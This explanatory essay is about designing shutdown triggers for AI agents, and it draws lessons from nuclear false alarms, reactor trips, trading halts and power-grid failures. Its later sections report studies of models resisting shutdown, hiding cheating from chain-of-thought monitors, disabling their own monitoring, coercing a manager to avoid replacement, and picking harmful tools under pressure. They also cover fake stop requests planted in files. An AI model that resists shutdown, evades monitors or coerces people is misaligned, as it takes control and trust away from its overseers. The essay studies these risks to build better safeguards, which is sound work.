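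The June 1980 incident supports Sagan's account of how accidents start. The messages that produced the false attack warning were a safeguard, meant to check the lines. The conference that was supposed to end the incident led to a plane taking off, and the effort to find the fault was followed by a second alert. The incident began with a failed chip, but chips do fail, and the design around this one turned a single wrong digit into a warning of hundreds of missiles.

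The high-reliability theorists can point to how the incidents ended. Trained officers correctly concluded within minutes that there was no attack, using sensors that didn't depend on the faulty equipment. There was also some learning, since fighters took off in November 1979 but not in June 1980. Bruce Blair, another expert on nuclear command, reported that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not lead to alert measures.

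Sagan doubted that organisations learn as much as they should. The National Security Archive summarises his complaint that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly. *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* (Odom, 1980) gives some support for this. In it, a White House aide argues against a new study of accidental war, warning that it could start debates about weaknesses in the command system that "we cannot win". He also gives a better reason, that the Pentagon had already done a large study.

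The absence of a war doesn't settle the dispute. If each of the four incidents had independently had a 10% chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all four would still have been about 66% (0.9⁴). Sagan also pointed out that the false alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

### Does the comparison work for AI?

Nobody can call back a nuclear missile launched because of a false alarm, but a company can usually restart an AI agent after a needless halt, so people should be much more certain before launching a missile than before halting an agent. Suppose that launching in response to a false alarm would do 100 times as much harm as launching in response to a real one would prevent. By the rule for deciding when a halt is worthwhile, a launch would make sense only if the alarm were more than 99% likely to be real.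 If a needless AI halt does a hundredth of the harm that a needed one prevents, halting makes sense when the alarm is more than about 1% likely to be real.

Petrov's patience is a poor model for someone responding to an alert about AI. He could wait for proof because waiting did not launch a counterattack. If a monitor reports that an agent is copying files to an outside server, and the person on call waits 23 minutes to be sure, as Petrov did, the agent may have finished by then. His reasoning would also transfer badly. He doubted the alarm because a nuclear attack with only five missiles made little sense, but an agent misusing its access might well start by copying a few files.

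SAC's order to start the bombers' engines is a closer parallel to an AI halt. SAC gave the order within two minutes, knowing that the data might be wrong, because it could have lost the bombers by waiting, and starting the engines needlessly did little harm. Hart and Goldwater called this prudent. The order still left the decision to attack with senior leaders, much as pausing an agent leaves people to decide whether to shut it down for good.

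Even a reversible step can have side effects. After the June alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and raise their own, starting a chain reaction. An American defence official replied only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good. Halting an AI agent could similarly set off alarms in other systems that were waiting for its output.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* gives another reason not to rely too heavily on having a person involved. The officers could see that the sensors showed no attack, but they still spent half an hour following procedures triggered by a display of random numbers. Their checklists had no option for saying they didn't trust the display. In the article's hypothetical, the same officers are looking at an assessment from a sophisticated AI system. Calling the centre that produced it might not help,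 because the people there might not know how the system reached its conclusion.

Someone who receives an alert from an AI monitor can't check whether it's right if all they get is the monitor's summary. They need evidence that didn't pass through the monitor, such as the agent's command log and the network's record of outgoing traffic. This is the most useful lesson of the American cases, where false attack warnings came through NORAD's computers and direct sensor data contradicted them.

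A second sensor can contradict an alarm only if it would already have detected a real danger. American satellites would have seen a real launch almost immediately. The Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to do the same, so Petrov could learn very little from a lack of radar contact in the first few minutes. In an AI company, a network log with no unusual traffic is good evidence against an alert that an agent is sending out data, but it is no evidence about whether the agent has tampered with its own monitoring.

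Keeping test data separate from live data also matters for AI, perhaps more than it did for NORAD, because a company has to stage dangerous behaviour to test its trigger. A test that looks realistic to the agent may also look realistic to staff. The company needs to label the test in a way that staff can verify and the agent can't see, and should run it on separate machines if possible. The routine messages that confirm a trigger is working should look nothing like an order to halt, so that a single faulty component can't turn a routine message into a halt order.

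People also need time to check whether an alarm is real. The Soviet procedure let leaders wait for explosions before they decided, and an automatic pause can provide that time for AI alerts. But the pause needs a clear way to end. On 3 June 1980, officers who knew within minutes that the alarm was false still took 33 minutes to stand down, slightly longer than OpenAI's staff have to clear an alert under its default-to-pause rule.

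## Automatic stops in reactors, stock markets and power grids

People made the final decision in nuclear early warning, but reactors, stock markets and power grids have triggers that act automatically. These triggers have fired often enough to show what can go wrong even when stopping is the right response.

### Reactors

Engineers call a nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown a trip or a scram. Sensors measure quantities such as the reactor's power and the pressure, temperature and flow of its coolant. Three or four separate channels usually monitor each quantity, and the reactor trips when readings from at least two of them pass a fixed limit. With four channels, technicians can take one out of service for testing and still have a two-out-of-three vote. In the most common type of reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. A trip cuts the current, and the rods fall in and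 stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. A power failure also releases the rods, so this part of the system is fail-closed.

Voting between channels doesn't help if the equipment that carries out the result fails. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the channels correctly signalled a trip, but both circuit breakers that should have cut the current stuck. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators then found that the breakers had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment. A company reviewing its AI halts should check what actually stopped the agent, since an engineer who acts quickly or an unrelated crash can hide a broken trigger.

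In the early 1980s a typical American reactor had several unplanned trips a year. Most now have fewer than one a year. A trip can be the right response to a real fault, such as a broken pump, rather than a false alarm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still counts these trips, and looks more closely at any reactor with more than three unplanned trips in 7,000 hours of operation, or about ten months.

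An automatic reactor shutdown, or trip, has risks of its own. Radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6% of the reactor's full power, so the cooling has to continue. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor tripped correctly within seconds of the first fault. But a stuck valve let coolant escape, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors tripped correctly when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

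Stopping an AI agent partway through a task can also be dangerous. If a trigger halts an agent while it is moving a hospital's records from an old database to a new one, some patients' records may be in neither database. Designers have to decide in advance which tasks the agent may finish or reverse, and they need a way to clean up that doesn't depend on the halted agent.

Restarting a reactor takes much longer than stopping it. After a trip from high power, xenon builds up in the fuel. This gas absorbs neutrons and can prevent a restart for a day or so. Staff also have to find out what caused the trip. The trip also takes a large power station off the grid without warning.

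### Trading halts since 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. US exchanges responded with circuit breakers, which halt all trading when the market falls far enough. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and advisers from large financial firms, shows how often they have changed the limits:

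| Year | Falls that halt trading | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points (12% and 19%) | Never fired |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points | Both fired on 27 October 1997, at about 4.5% and 7% |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | Did not fire in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% | The 7% halt fired four times in March 2020 |

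The 1997 halts were triggered too easily because the exchanges had set the limits in points. The Dow had risen so much since 1988 that 350 points was a fall of only 4.5%, which had happened on 11 earlier days since 1945. As agents took on more work, an AI trigger set at a fixed amount, such as 50 gigabytes of outgoing data a day, would become stricter in the same way.

On 24 August 2015 the market-wide breaker did not trigger because of stale data. By then it followed the S&P 500, a broader index that mostly uses prices from each company's home exchange. According to a staff summary from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the New York Stock Exchange had started trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies five minutes after the market opened. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the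 rest. The published index fell 5.2%, while the most heavily traded fund that tracks it fell 7.8%, beyond the breaker's threshold.

A separate rule halts trading in a single stock or fund for a few minutes when its price moves too fast. It triggered 1,278 halts on August 24, 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Many of the halts were repeats. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds, of which 90 had at least one halt. Of those 90, 16 had only one halt and one had 11.

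Most of the halts probably did little to stop the fall, because 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows (Nadig, 2015, *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*). A rule that reacts to any sharp movement also interrupts a recovery. Similarly, an AI agent that deletes files or cancels passwords to undo its own mistake may look as suspicious to a monitor as one that is causing damage.

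The breaker worked better in March 2020, when it halted trading four times. It stopped more than 9,000 stocks and funds on time, and every company in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. However, the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index had to stop them by hand after hearing about the halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts across the four halts before the exchange stopped futures trading.

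### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a stock market circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, rose or fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it rose or fell 7%.

*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, describes what followed. On 4 January, the first day of trading, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m., which halted trading for 15 minutes. By 1:33 p.m. it was down 7%, and the market closed. On 7 January the index reached the 5% limit at 9:42 a.m. and the 7% limit at 9:58, so the market was open for only about a minute between the two halts. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Shares in Shanghai were then 12% below where they had been at the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at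 the Bank of Finland.

The regulator's spokesman denied that the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump, but accepted that it had done more harm than good. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the two triggers were too low and too close together. The American exchanges had learned this in 1997, when their second trigger also closed the market for the day. Many of the exchanges believed that traders had sold after the first halt because they expected the second.

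### The magnet effect

In what economists call the magnet effect, traders who fear being locked in by a halt sell early, and their selling brings the halt closer.

Suppose a fund has to sell some shares today. Waiting an hour would normally get it a price 1% better, but if the market closes first, being unable to sell will cost it 10%. If *q* is the chance of a closure, waiting is worthwhile when:

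- (1 − *q*) × 1 > *q* × 10, which means *q* is below about 9%

Once enough funds think the chance of a halt is above 9%, they all sell, which raises the chance further. For a 15-minute halt that would cost it only 0.5%, a fund would sell only if *q* were above about 67%. The magnet effect should therefore be much stronger for a long halt than for a short one.

The Chinese data fits this fairly well. Jian and colleagues studied second-by-second records of CSI 300 futures. As the index approached a trigger, sudden price jumps became more likely and more traders wanted to trade immediately, but the supply of standing offers did not change. Before the breaker existed, approaching the same levels had no such effect. However, the chance of a further fall and the ordinary level of volatility did not change near a trigger, and the breaker lasted only four days. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*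 (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which volatility rises sharply near a trigger, and reports support for it in market data.

Other analyses have found no magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt and so push the market towards it. According to the World Federation of Exchanges, the stock exchanges' trade association, American traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group also saw no evidence of the effect at 7% or 13%, the first two thresholds for a halt. It noted that the market fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and that it fell further after each of the four halts that month but never reached 13%.

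Two things weaken this evidence. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second, so traders had little time to rush to sell before trading stopped. The exchanges were also judging their own rules. But the American and Chinese results don't really conflict. American traders faced a 15-minute pause next, and the market would close for the day only after a 20% fall, while the Chinese trigger for closing the market was two percentage points past the first halt. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger, which has never fired.

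AI triggers could also have a magnet effect, in which the prospect of a shutdown makes agents or customers rush to act before it happens. If an agent's session ends at the third refusal and the agent has already had two, an agent with a harmful plan has a reason to take its most valuable step immediately. Honest customers might also rush to submit large jobs if they heard that a provider was about to suspend a model. This is another reason to start with a short pause and require much stronger evidence for a full shutdown, since agents and customers would have less reason to hurry. If the agent can see how close it is to the limit, the limit also has to be low enough that one last step can't do much damage.

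### The British power cut of August 2019

A power grid has to match supply and demand from second to second. In Britain the current alternates at about 50 hertz, and this frequency drops when supply falls short of demand. Power stations, trains and factories have their own automatic protection against abnormal power, so one disturbance can set off thousands of triggers.

Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by Britain's energy regulator, reconstructs one such case:

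- At 16:52:33 lightning struck a transmission line. The fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, but small generators producing about 150 megawatts disconnected.
- Within about a second, the Hornsea 1 wind farm cut its output by 737 megawatts, and a steam turbine at Little Barford power station, producing 244, shut down.
- The frequency was now falling so fast that another 350 to 430 megawatts of small generators disconnected unnecessarily.
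- About a minute after the lightning, a gas turbine at Little Barford shut down, taking away 210 megawatts. At 49 hertz, supply fell by about 200 more.
- Below 48.8 hertz, an automatic system cut off 1.15 million customers to save the rest of the grid.

On 9 August 2019, Britain's power grid lost at least 1,990 megawatts but had backup for only 1,000. National Grid ESO, the company that ran the grid, says in its *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) that the rules required enough backup to cover the largest loss a single source could cause, which was 1,000 megawatts. The rules didn't allow for several sources failing together.

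The last step also achieved less than it should have. It disconnected 892 megawatts of demand, but the load on the national grid fell by only 350. Ofgem inferred that about 550 megawatts of small generators had gone offline at the same time, and couldn't explain why.

All customers had power again within 45 minutes. Two local network companies had reconnected their customers before the grid operator told them to, which Ofgem said could have jeopardised the recovery. The companies agreed to pay £1.5 million between them.

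Some trains took much longer to recover. The frequency was below 49 hertz for only about 33 seconds, but 29 trains of two related types shut down within a fifth of a second, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020). Drivers restarted seven of them. The other 22 needed a technician with a laptop, and there weren't enough technicians nearby. Passengers had to leave 30 trains, including some stuck behind the others, and the railway cancelled 371 services.

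The 22 trains had newer software. Siemens, the manufacturer, had realised that a driver trying to keep to the timetable might reset a train without knowing that it had a serious electrical fault, and so start a fire. It therefore prevented drivers from resetting some shutdowns. This restriction was sensible, but Siemens also applied it to shutdowns caused by low supply frequency, which is not a fault in the train. The Office of Rail and Road says that most of the other faults covered by the restriction would affect one train at a time. A drop in frequency affects every train on the line, and those with the same software all respond in the same way.

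### Data centres in Virginia

On 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid. This cut demand rather than supply, so frequency and voltage rose, though not to dangerous levels. *Incident Review*, published by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that the data centres' own equipment had disconnected them, not the power companies.

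A component on a power line failed, and the line's controls tried several times to reconnect the line, as designed, in case the fault had cleared. This caused six brief drops in voltage within 82 seconds. Many data centres were set to switch to backup power after three such drops within a minute and to stay on it until someone switched them back by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand disconnected at the third drop and stayed off for hours.

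AI triggers also commonly use counting rules, such as the limit of three refusals in a row for Codex and Claude Code. These rules depend on each count being new evidence. If an agent's software automatically resends a failed request, one mistaken refusal could turn into three and end the session. Counting repeated refusals of the same request only once would avoid this, but then an agent could keep trying the same forbidden action without reaching the limit. Stopping harmless software from resending refused requests would be better.

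The problem has since grown. On 22 July 2026, data centres using 2,970 megawatts disconnected after a fault on another Virginia line. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reports that this raised the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect. In total, demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts. PJM brought supply and demand back within their limits in nine minutes.

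*3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a Power Magazine commentary by an electrical engineer at Amazon, argues that no individual setting was wrong. Each data centre disconnects early because switching to batteries costs it almost nothing and losing power costs it a great deal. But companies copied the same designs from site to site, and nobody checked what would happen if all the sites disconnected at once. Six days before the July 2026 event, federal regulators had ordered NERC to propose binding standards for such sites by the end of the year. Requirements to stay connected through brief disturbances will probably follow in 2027.

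### When many services depend on one AI model

Copies of an AI model are even more alike than trains with the same software. If thousands of companies run agents on one model, a single harmless event could halt most of the agents within minutes. For example, a change to a popular website could make ordinary requests look suspicious. Each halt might be reasonable by itself, and a company that tests its trigger on one agent at a time would not discover the problem.

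For each condition that fires a trigger, designers should therefore ask whether it could occur everywhere at once. Siemens's trains could safely have restarted by themselves when the frequency returned to normal, because that showed the danger had passed. An AI company can't rely on such a sign as easily, because a halted agent may have stopped doing suspicious things only because it has stopped doing anything. A burst of simultaneous alarms could also reflect a real threat, such as attackers finding a way to misuse every copy of the agent. The alarms therefore need to go quickly to someone who can see all of them and tell a faulty website from an attack.

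Halting one model can also disrupt others. Its customers might switch to a rival provider, and the sudden extra traffic could overload that provider or set off its own limits, much as the first group of data centres set off the second. The halted model may also be monitoring other agents. If those agents are fail-closed, they will stop when their monitor does. If they aren't, they will keep running unmonitored.

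Restarting everything at once can cause a fresh failure. Suppose a model is halted for an hour while its customers' requests pile up. If the provider has 25% more capacity than it normally needs, clearing the backlog will take four hours, and longer if customers' software keeps resending unanswered requests. NERC wants large power users to agree beforehand on how fast they will reconnect, and an AI provider could similarly plan to readmit customers in groups. This would also limit the harm if the restart was a mistake. But as the British network companies showed, people will reconnect early if they can, so the provider needs to control access centrally.

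### Planned fallback

Hospitals have backup generators because a power cut could kill patients. Some proposals would require AI providers to prepare a similar fallback, usually an older, weaker model that they have more reason to trust. In an emergency, the provider would halt the dangerous model and redirect customers' requests to the older one, with instructions already adapted to it. A company that used the halted model to look for cyberattacks, for example, might detect them less reliably for a few days and call in human experts to compensate.

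A fallback mainly helps by reducing the harm that halting does, which makes a halt easier to justify. Suppose a needless halt does 100 units of harm and a needed one prevents a net 900. By the cost rule, halting is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 10%. If a fallback cut the harm from a needless halt to 10 units and left the benefit of a needed one the same, the cut-off would be about 1%. The usual argument for requiring fallbacks by law is that the provider would pay for them while much of the benefit went to other people.

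A student can do without an AI tutor for a week, but an AI system that controls machinery may need a replacement within seconds, which requires keeping spare computers ready. There probably won't be enough of them for everyone, so the provider has to decide beforehand which customers get them first. In Britain, the automatic power cut-off disconnected two hospitals and an airport along with ordinary customers, and Ofgem told the network companies to consider how to avoid this.

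If a provider halts a model because attackers have learned to manipulate it, switching to an older model may not help, because the same trick may work on that one too. If developers distrust several generations of models, the last trusted one may be too weak to do the work. For critical services, a simple program or a trained person could be a better fallback, as long as someone maintains the program and the person keeps practicing.

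Nobody can be sure that a fallback works until they have used it. In the British power cut, the hospitals' generators started, but the backup supplies at some water pumping stations didn't connect automatically, and several thousand customers had trouble with their water. American exchanges rehearse market-wide halts four times a year, and the Working Group wanted important trading firms to take part at least once. An AI provider could rehearse its fallback by moving a few customers to the older model for an hour, at a time agreed with them.

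## Experiments on whether AI models accept being stopped

Some shutdown triggers for AI agents use outside software to end the process, whatever the agent is doing at the time. Others send the agent a message, which the model reads along with the rest of its task, so whether the agent stops depends partly on the model. Since 2025, several groups have measured how often models continue after being told to stop.

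### Palisade's shutdown test

The best-known results come from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In 2025 its researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve, which the models requested one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut the machine down. A model that let the script run couldn't finish the list. Palisade counted a trial as resistance if the model got around the shutdown and kept going.

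Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Nobody had told them to allow a shutdown, so they were arguably just finishing their task. When the user's message told them to allow it, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the message added that they should allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2% only when the message put shutdown above every other instruction.

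*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that models in Palisade's tests were consistently more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, even though the standing instructions there rank above anything the user types. One of the models, OpenAI's o4-mini, resisted in 23.4% of 1,000 runs.

Thorstad doesn't think Palisade's results show much about catastrophes, because Palisade used only one task, nothing harmful depended on it, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance once the user's message mentioned shutdown. He is right about the single task. But the models that resisted most were also the most capable of the thirteen, which is a bad sign if the pattern holds. The harmlessness of the task isn't reassuring either, because shutdown triggers exist for dangerous runs, and a model's behaviour in a maths quiz is a poor guide to what it would do in one.

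### Conflicting instructions

Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a duller explanation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, argue that the models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and no clear way to rank them. The team built its own version of the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions:

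| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown comes before everything else, and how to do it | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

The 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's figures because the DeepMind team counted as a failure anything except an immediate request for the next problem, even an attempt to hand in the answers early. A model that valued its own survival should have been most likely to resist under the fourth condition. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in at least 500 runs.

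Gemini's written reasoning suggests why the other runs failed. In a third of the failures under the first condition and 89% under the second, the reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, and the player assumes the announcement is a trick. A reader of the post was unconvinced, arguing that someone told to give up their pen if asked during a maths quiz wouldn't normally hide it.

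A one-week student project, BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, reproduced both results on a small scale. o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions, but never with DeepMind's wording.

Even if a model never resists in 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance could be as high as about 0.3% (at the 95% confidence level), and after 100 runs it could be 3%. At 0.3%, a company that halted agents 10,000 times a month might see up to 30 failures a month. The DeepMind team also improved its wording after seeing how the model failed. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well in DeepMind's version of the test, so a company writing its first stop message won't know which wording it needs.

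### Stop requests during ordinary work

The newest tests are much closer to how people use agents. *ShutdownMod* takes recordings of agents working on software, inserts a stop request partway through, and records what a model does next. The researchers tested seven recent models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, trying six kinds of request at each of ten points in every recording, for a total of 63,000 trials.

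When models could check the request's signature, they failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming problems, 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions, and 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks. The researchers had also run a smaller version without the check. On the command-line tasks, they tried a third test as well, hiding fake stop requests in the files and data that the agent was reading:

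| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without signatures, the models that stopped most reliably for genuine requests were also the easiest to stop with fake ones. Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests, but also 23% of the genuine ones. This looks more like a general distrust of unsigned orders than stubbornness. When it could check for a signature, it obeyed every genuine request on these tasks. The researchers didn't repeat the fake requests with the check available, so it isn't known how well signatures would get models to obey genuine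 requests while ignoring fake ones.

The wording of the request affected whether models stopped here too. Every request told the model to stop immediately, but without the check, models carried on in 31.1% of command-line trials when the request said they had almost used up their token budget (the amount of text they may process), compared with 3.1% when it said a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt. Kimi K3 treated one budget warning as a reason to finish quickly. A trigger's message should therefore be an order from a named authority, and shouldn't mention a limit that the agent might rush to finish before reaching.

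In 385 of the 502 failures in runs without a signature check, the model kept working without refusing or asking for more time. A company that counted only explicit refusals would have missed about three-quarters of these failures.

*ShutdownMod* can't detect an agent that prevents anyone from asking it to stop, because every trial starts with a request to stop. It also covers only software work. The researchers blocked the models' commands, so a failure to stop had no consequences. Anyone building a trigger can block commands too. *The Law of Stop* observes that a model's output can't resist anything until a program executes it. A trigger should therefore stop executing the agent's commands before telling the model to stop. The model's answer will then affect how tidily the work ends, but not whether it ends. The only exception is anything the agent has already started elsewhere, which the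 trigger has to stop separately.

### When alerts feed back into training

Training a model on its trigger's alerts can hide a behaviour instead of removing it. Suppose a model is learning to write programs and can pass some of the tests by cheating. An honest attempt earns 0.5 on average and cheating earns 1. The developers subtract 1 whenever a monitor that reads the model's reasoning flags it. The monitor flags 90% of cheating when the model has written out its plan, but only 10% when it hasn't. The average rewards are:

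- cheating with a written plan: 1 − 0.9 = 0.1
- honest work: 0.5
- cheating without a written plan: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

The penalty works at first because open cheating earns less reward than honest work. But if the model ever cheats without writing down its plan, it earns the most reward, and training reinforces this behavior. The monitor then raises far fewer alerts, although the cheating continues.

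In 2025, OpenAI's researchers reported that when they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to leave the intention out and kept cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at several organisations, describes written reasoning as useful to monitor but possibly fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their training decisions affect it.

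A company that trains on its trigger's alerts can't use a fall in alerts as evidence that the model has improved. It needs a second monitor whose results never reach training. Staff also shouldn't use that second monitor to choose between versions of a model, because repeatedly picking the version with the fewest alerts is a slower way of training on them. Halting an agent because of its reasoning causes this problem only if the halt, or the resulting loss of work, lowers the reward in training.

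OpenAI's policy is not to grade models' written reasoning directly in training. Guan, Wang and colleagues released some of the tests OpenAI uses to track whether its models' reasoning is still worth monitoring in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic describes not training on the model's reasoning as a continuing practice in its *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025).

Both companies have since admitted doing this by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, one of which had already had a separate, smaller leak. Redwood, a non-profit that researches AI safety, thinks that someone reading 100 random samples would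 probably have caught the larger error. With 8% of episodes affected, a check of 100 samples would miss it about once in 4,000 attempts. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller leak, which affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes.

At OpenAI, the systems that grade training runs could see the reasoning of several released models, in about 1.5% of episodes for one of them, but OpenAI found no clear harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts this but gives a 3% chance that the training taught models not to mention worrying aims. OpenAI's measurements would probably have missed something so rare. The reviewer suspects that other influences matter more. New models learn partly from the outputs of older ones, so they can inherit a habit of leaving things out, and training that penalises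 only a model's answers can also change its reasoning.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A shutdown trigger that relies only on a model's written reasoning may therefore miss more each year, even if its threshold stays the same.

### Agents under pressure

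*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Scale AI and the University of Maryland, puts agents under a different kind of pressure from a stop request by making them choose between failing a task and breaking a rule. Each of its 5,874 tasks gives an agent two tools that could finish the job, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning about the damage the harmful one would do. The safe tool then keeps returning errors that aren't the agent's fault.

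The researchers applied six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, money, scarce resources and threats to the agent's own survival, and increased the pressure in steps. They tested each kind in 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-copying. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on their measure of how often a model picks the harmful tool. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score of the four models that they examined most closely, but its score also rose significantly between no pressure and high pressure.

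Giving the harmful tool an innocent-sounding name raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the tool's description and the warnings stayed the same. If the agent's monitor is a similar model, the same name might mislead both.

The tools were simulations, so nobody was in danger. The University of Maryland's *Study: Future AI Needs Stronger Safeguards* (2025) describes agents copying themselves onto private computers around the world, but the agents only chose a tool that would supposedly have done so. The 79% figure is not a forecast for ordinary use, since the researchers deliberately broke the safe tool in every task. The models tested are also old by now.

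Still, a trigger can create a mild version of the same situation. If Codex's reviewer refuses a request and there is no safer method, each further refusal leaves the agent with fewer ways to finish and presumably makes it more likely to try something worse. This is a good reason to halt after a few refusals instead of refusing indefinitely, and to lower the threshold for the rest of the session once refusals begin. Shabihi wants developers to train models to accept failure, which would help more than either of these measures.

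### Behaviour and motive

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened their own monitoring during routine coding work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company said it had no "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

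It is also hard to tell from experiments why a model resists being stopped, though they can change one condition at a time. In one test, Gemini stopped resisting once its instructions no longer conflicted, so the conflict explains most of its resistance. But Anthropic's 2025 tests suggest that models can resist without such a conflict. In a fictional company, most models tried to coerce a manager who planned to replace them, even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement shared the company's aims. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

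Models' own explanations don't establish why they fail to stop. In *ShutdownMod*'s command-line tasks, 38.6% of the failures came with a complaint that the request looked suspicious, and 22.0% with a statement that the task came first. On the programming problems, just over half of the failures came with no explanation. In the recorded developer sessions, 60.8% of failures came after the signature had passed the check, so doubts about who sent the request are an unlikely cause of those. In 18.5% of the failures in those sessions, the model agreed to stop and then chose the option to postpone, which looks more like picking the wrong option by mistake than resistance.

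One reader of the DeepMind post argued that a model's motive for resisting shutdown hardly matters. In the reader's view, a model that works out that a shutdown would interfere with its task, and acts on that, is already following the reasoning that safety researchers worry about, and developers can't write an instruction against every such action. One of the researchers replied that a goal from the user's message is very different from one that a model carries from task to task, because a sentence in the message can limit the first kind.

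A trigger that works from outside an agent stops it whatever its motive, but the reason it misbehaved matters when the company decides how to restart it. The company can fix a misread instruction by rewriting it and testing the new wording a few thousand times before carrying on. If the agent has learned to avoid monitoring, better wording may not help, and the same training may have affected every other copy of the model. A company that can't tell which happened should restart the agent only under conditions that would be safe even if it had learned to avoid monitoring.

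## How control evaluations test a trigger

A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would work if a model tried to defeat them. A company can run one even if it can't tell whether the model has learned to avoid monitoring. The testers create simulated attacks, often by telling a model to misbehave, and count how many the safeguards catch.

A control evaluation assumes that a model will attempt something harmful and measures how often such attempts would succeed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains why this is separate from whether the model behaves well. For an AI to cause harm, it has to attempt something harmful and succeed. If there is a 1% chance of an attempt and half of all attempts would succeed, the chance of harm is 0.5%. But if the company has misjudged the model and an attempt is certain, the chance of harm is 50%.

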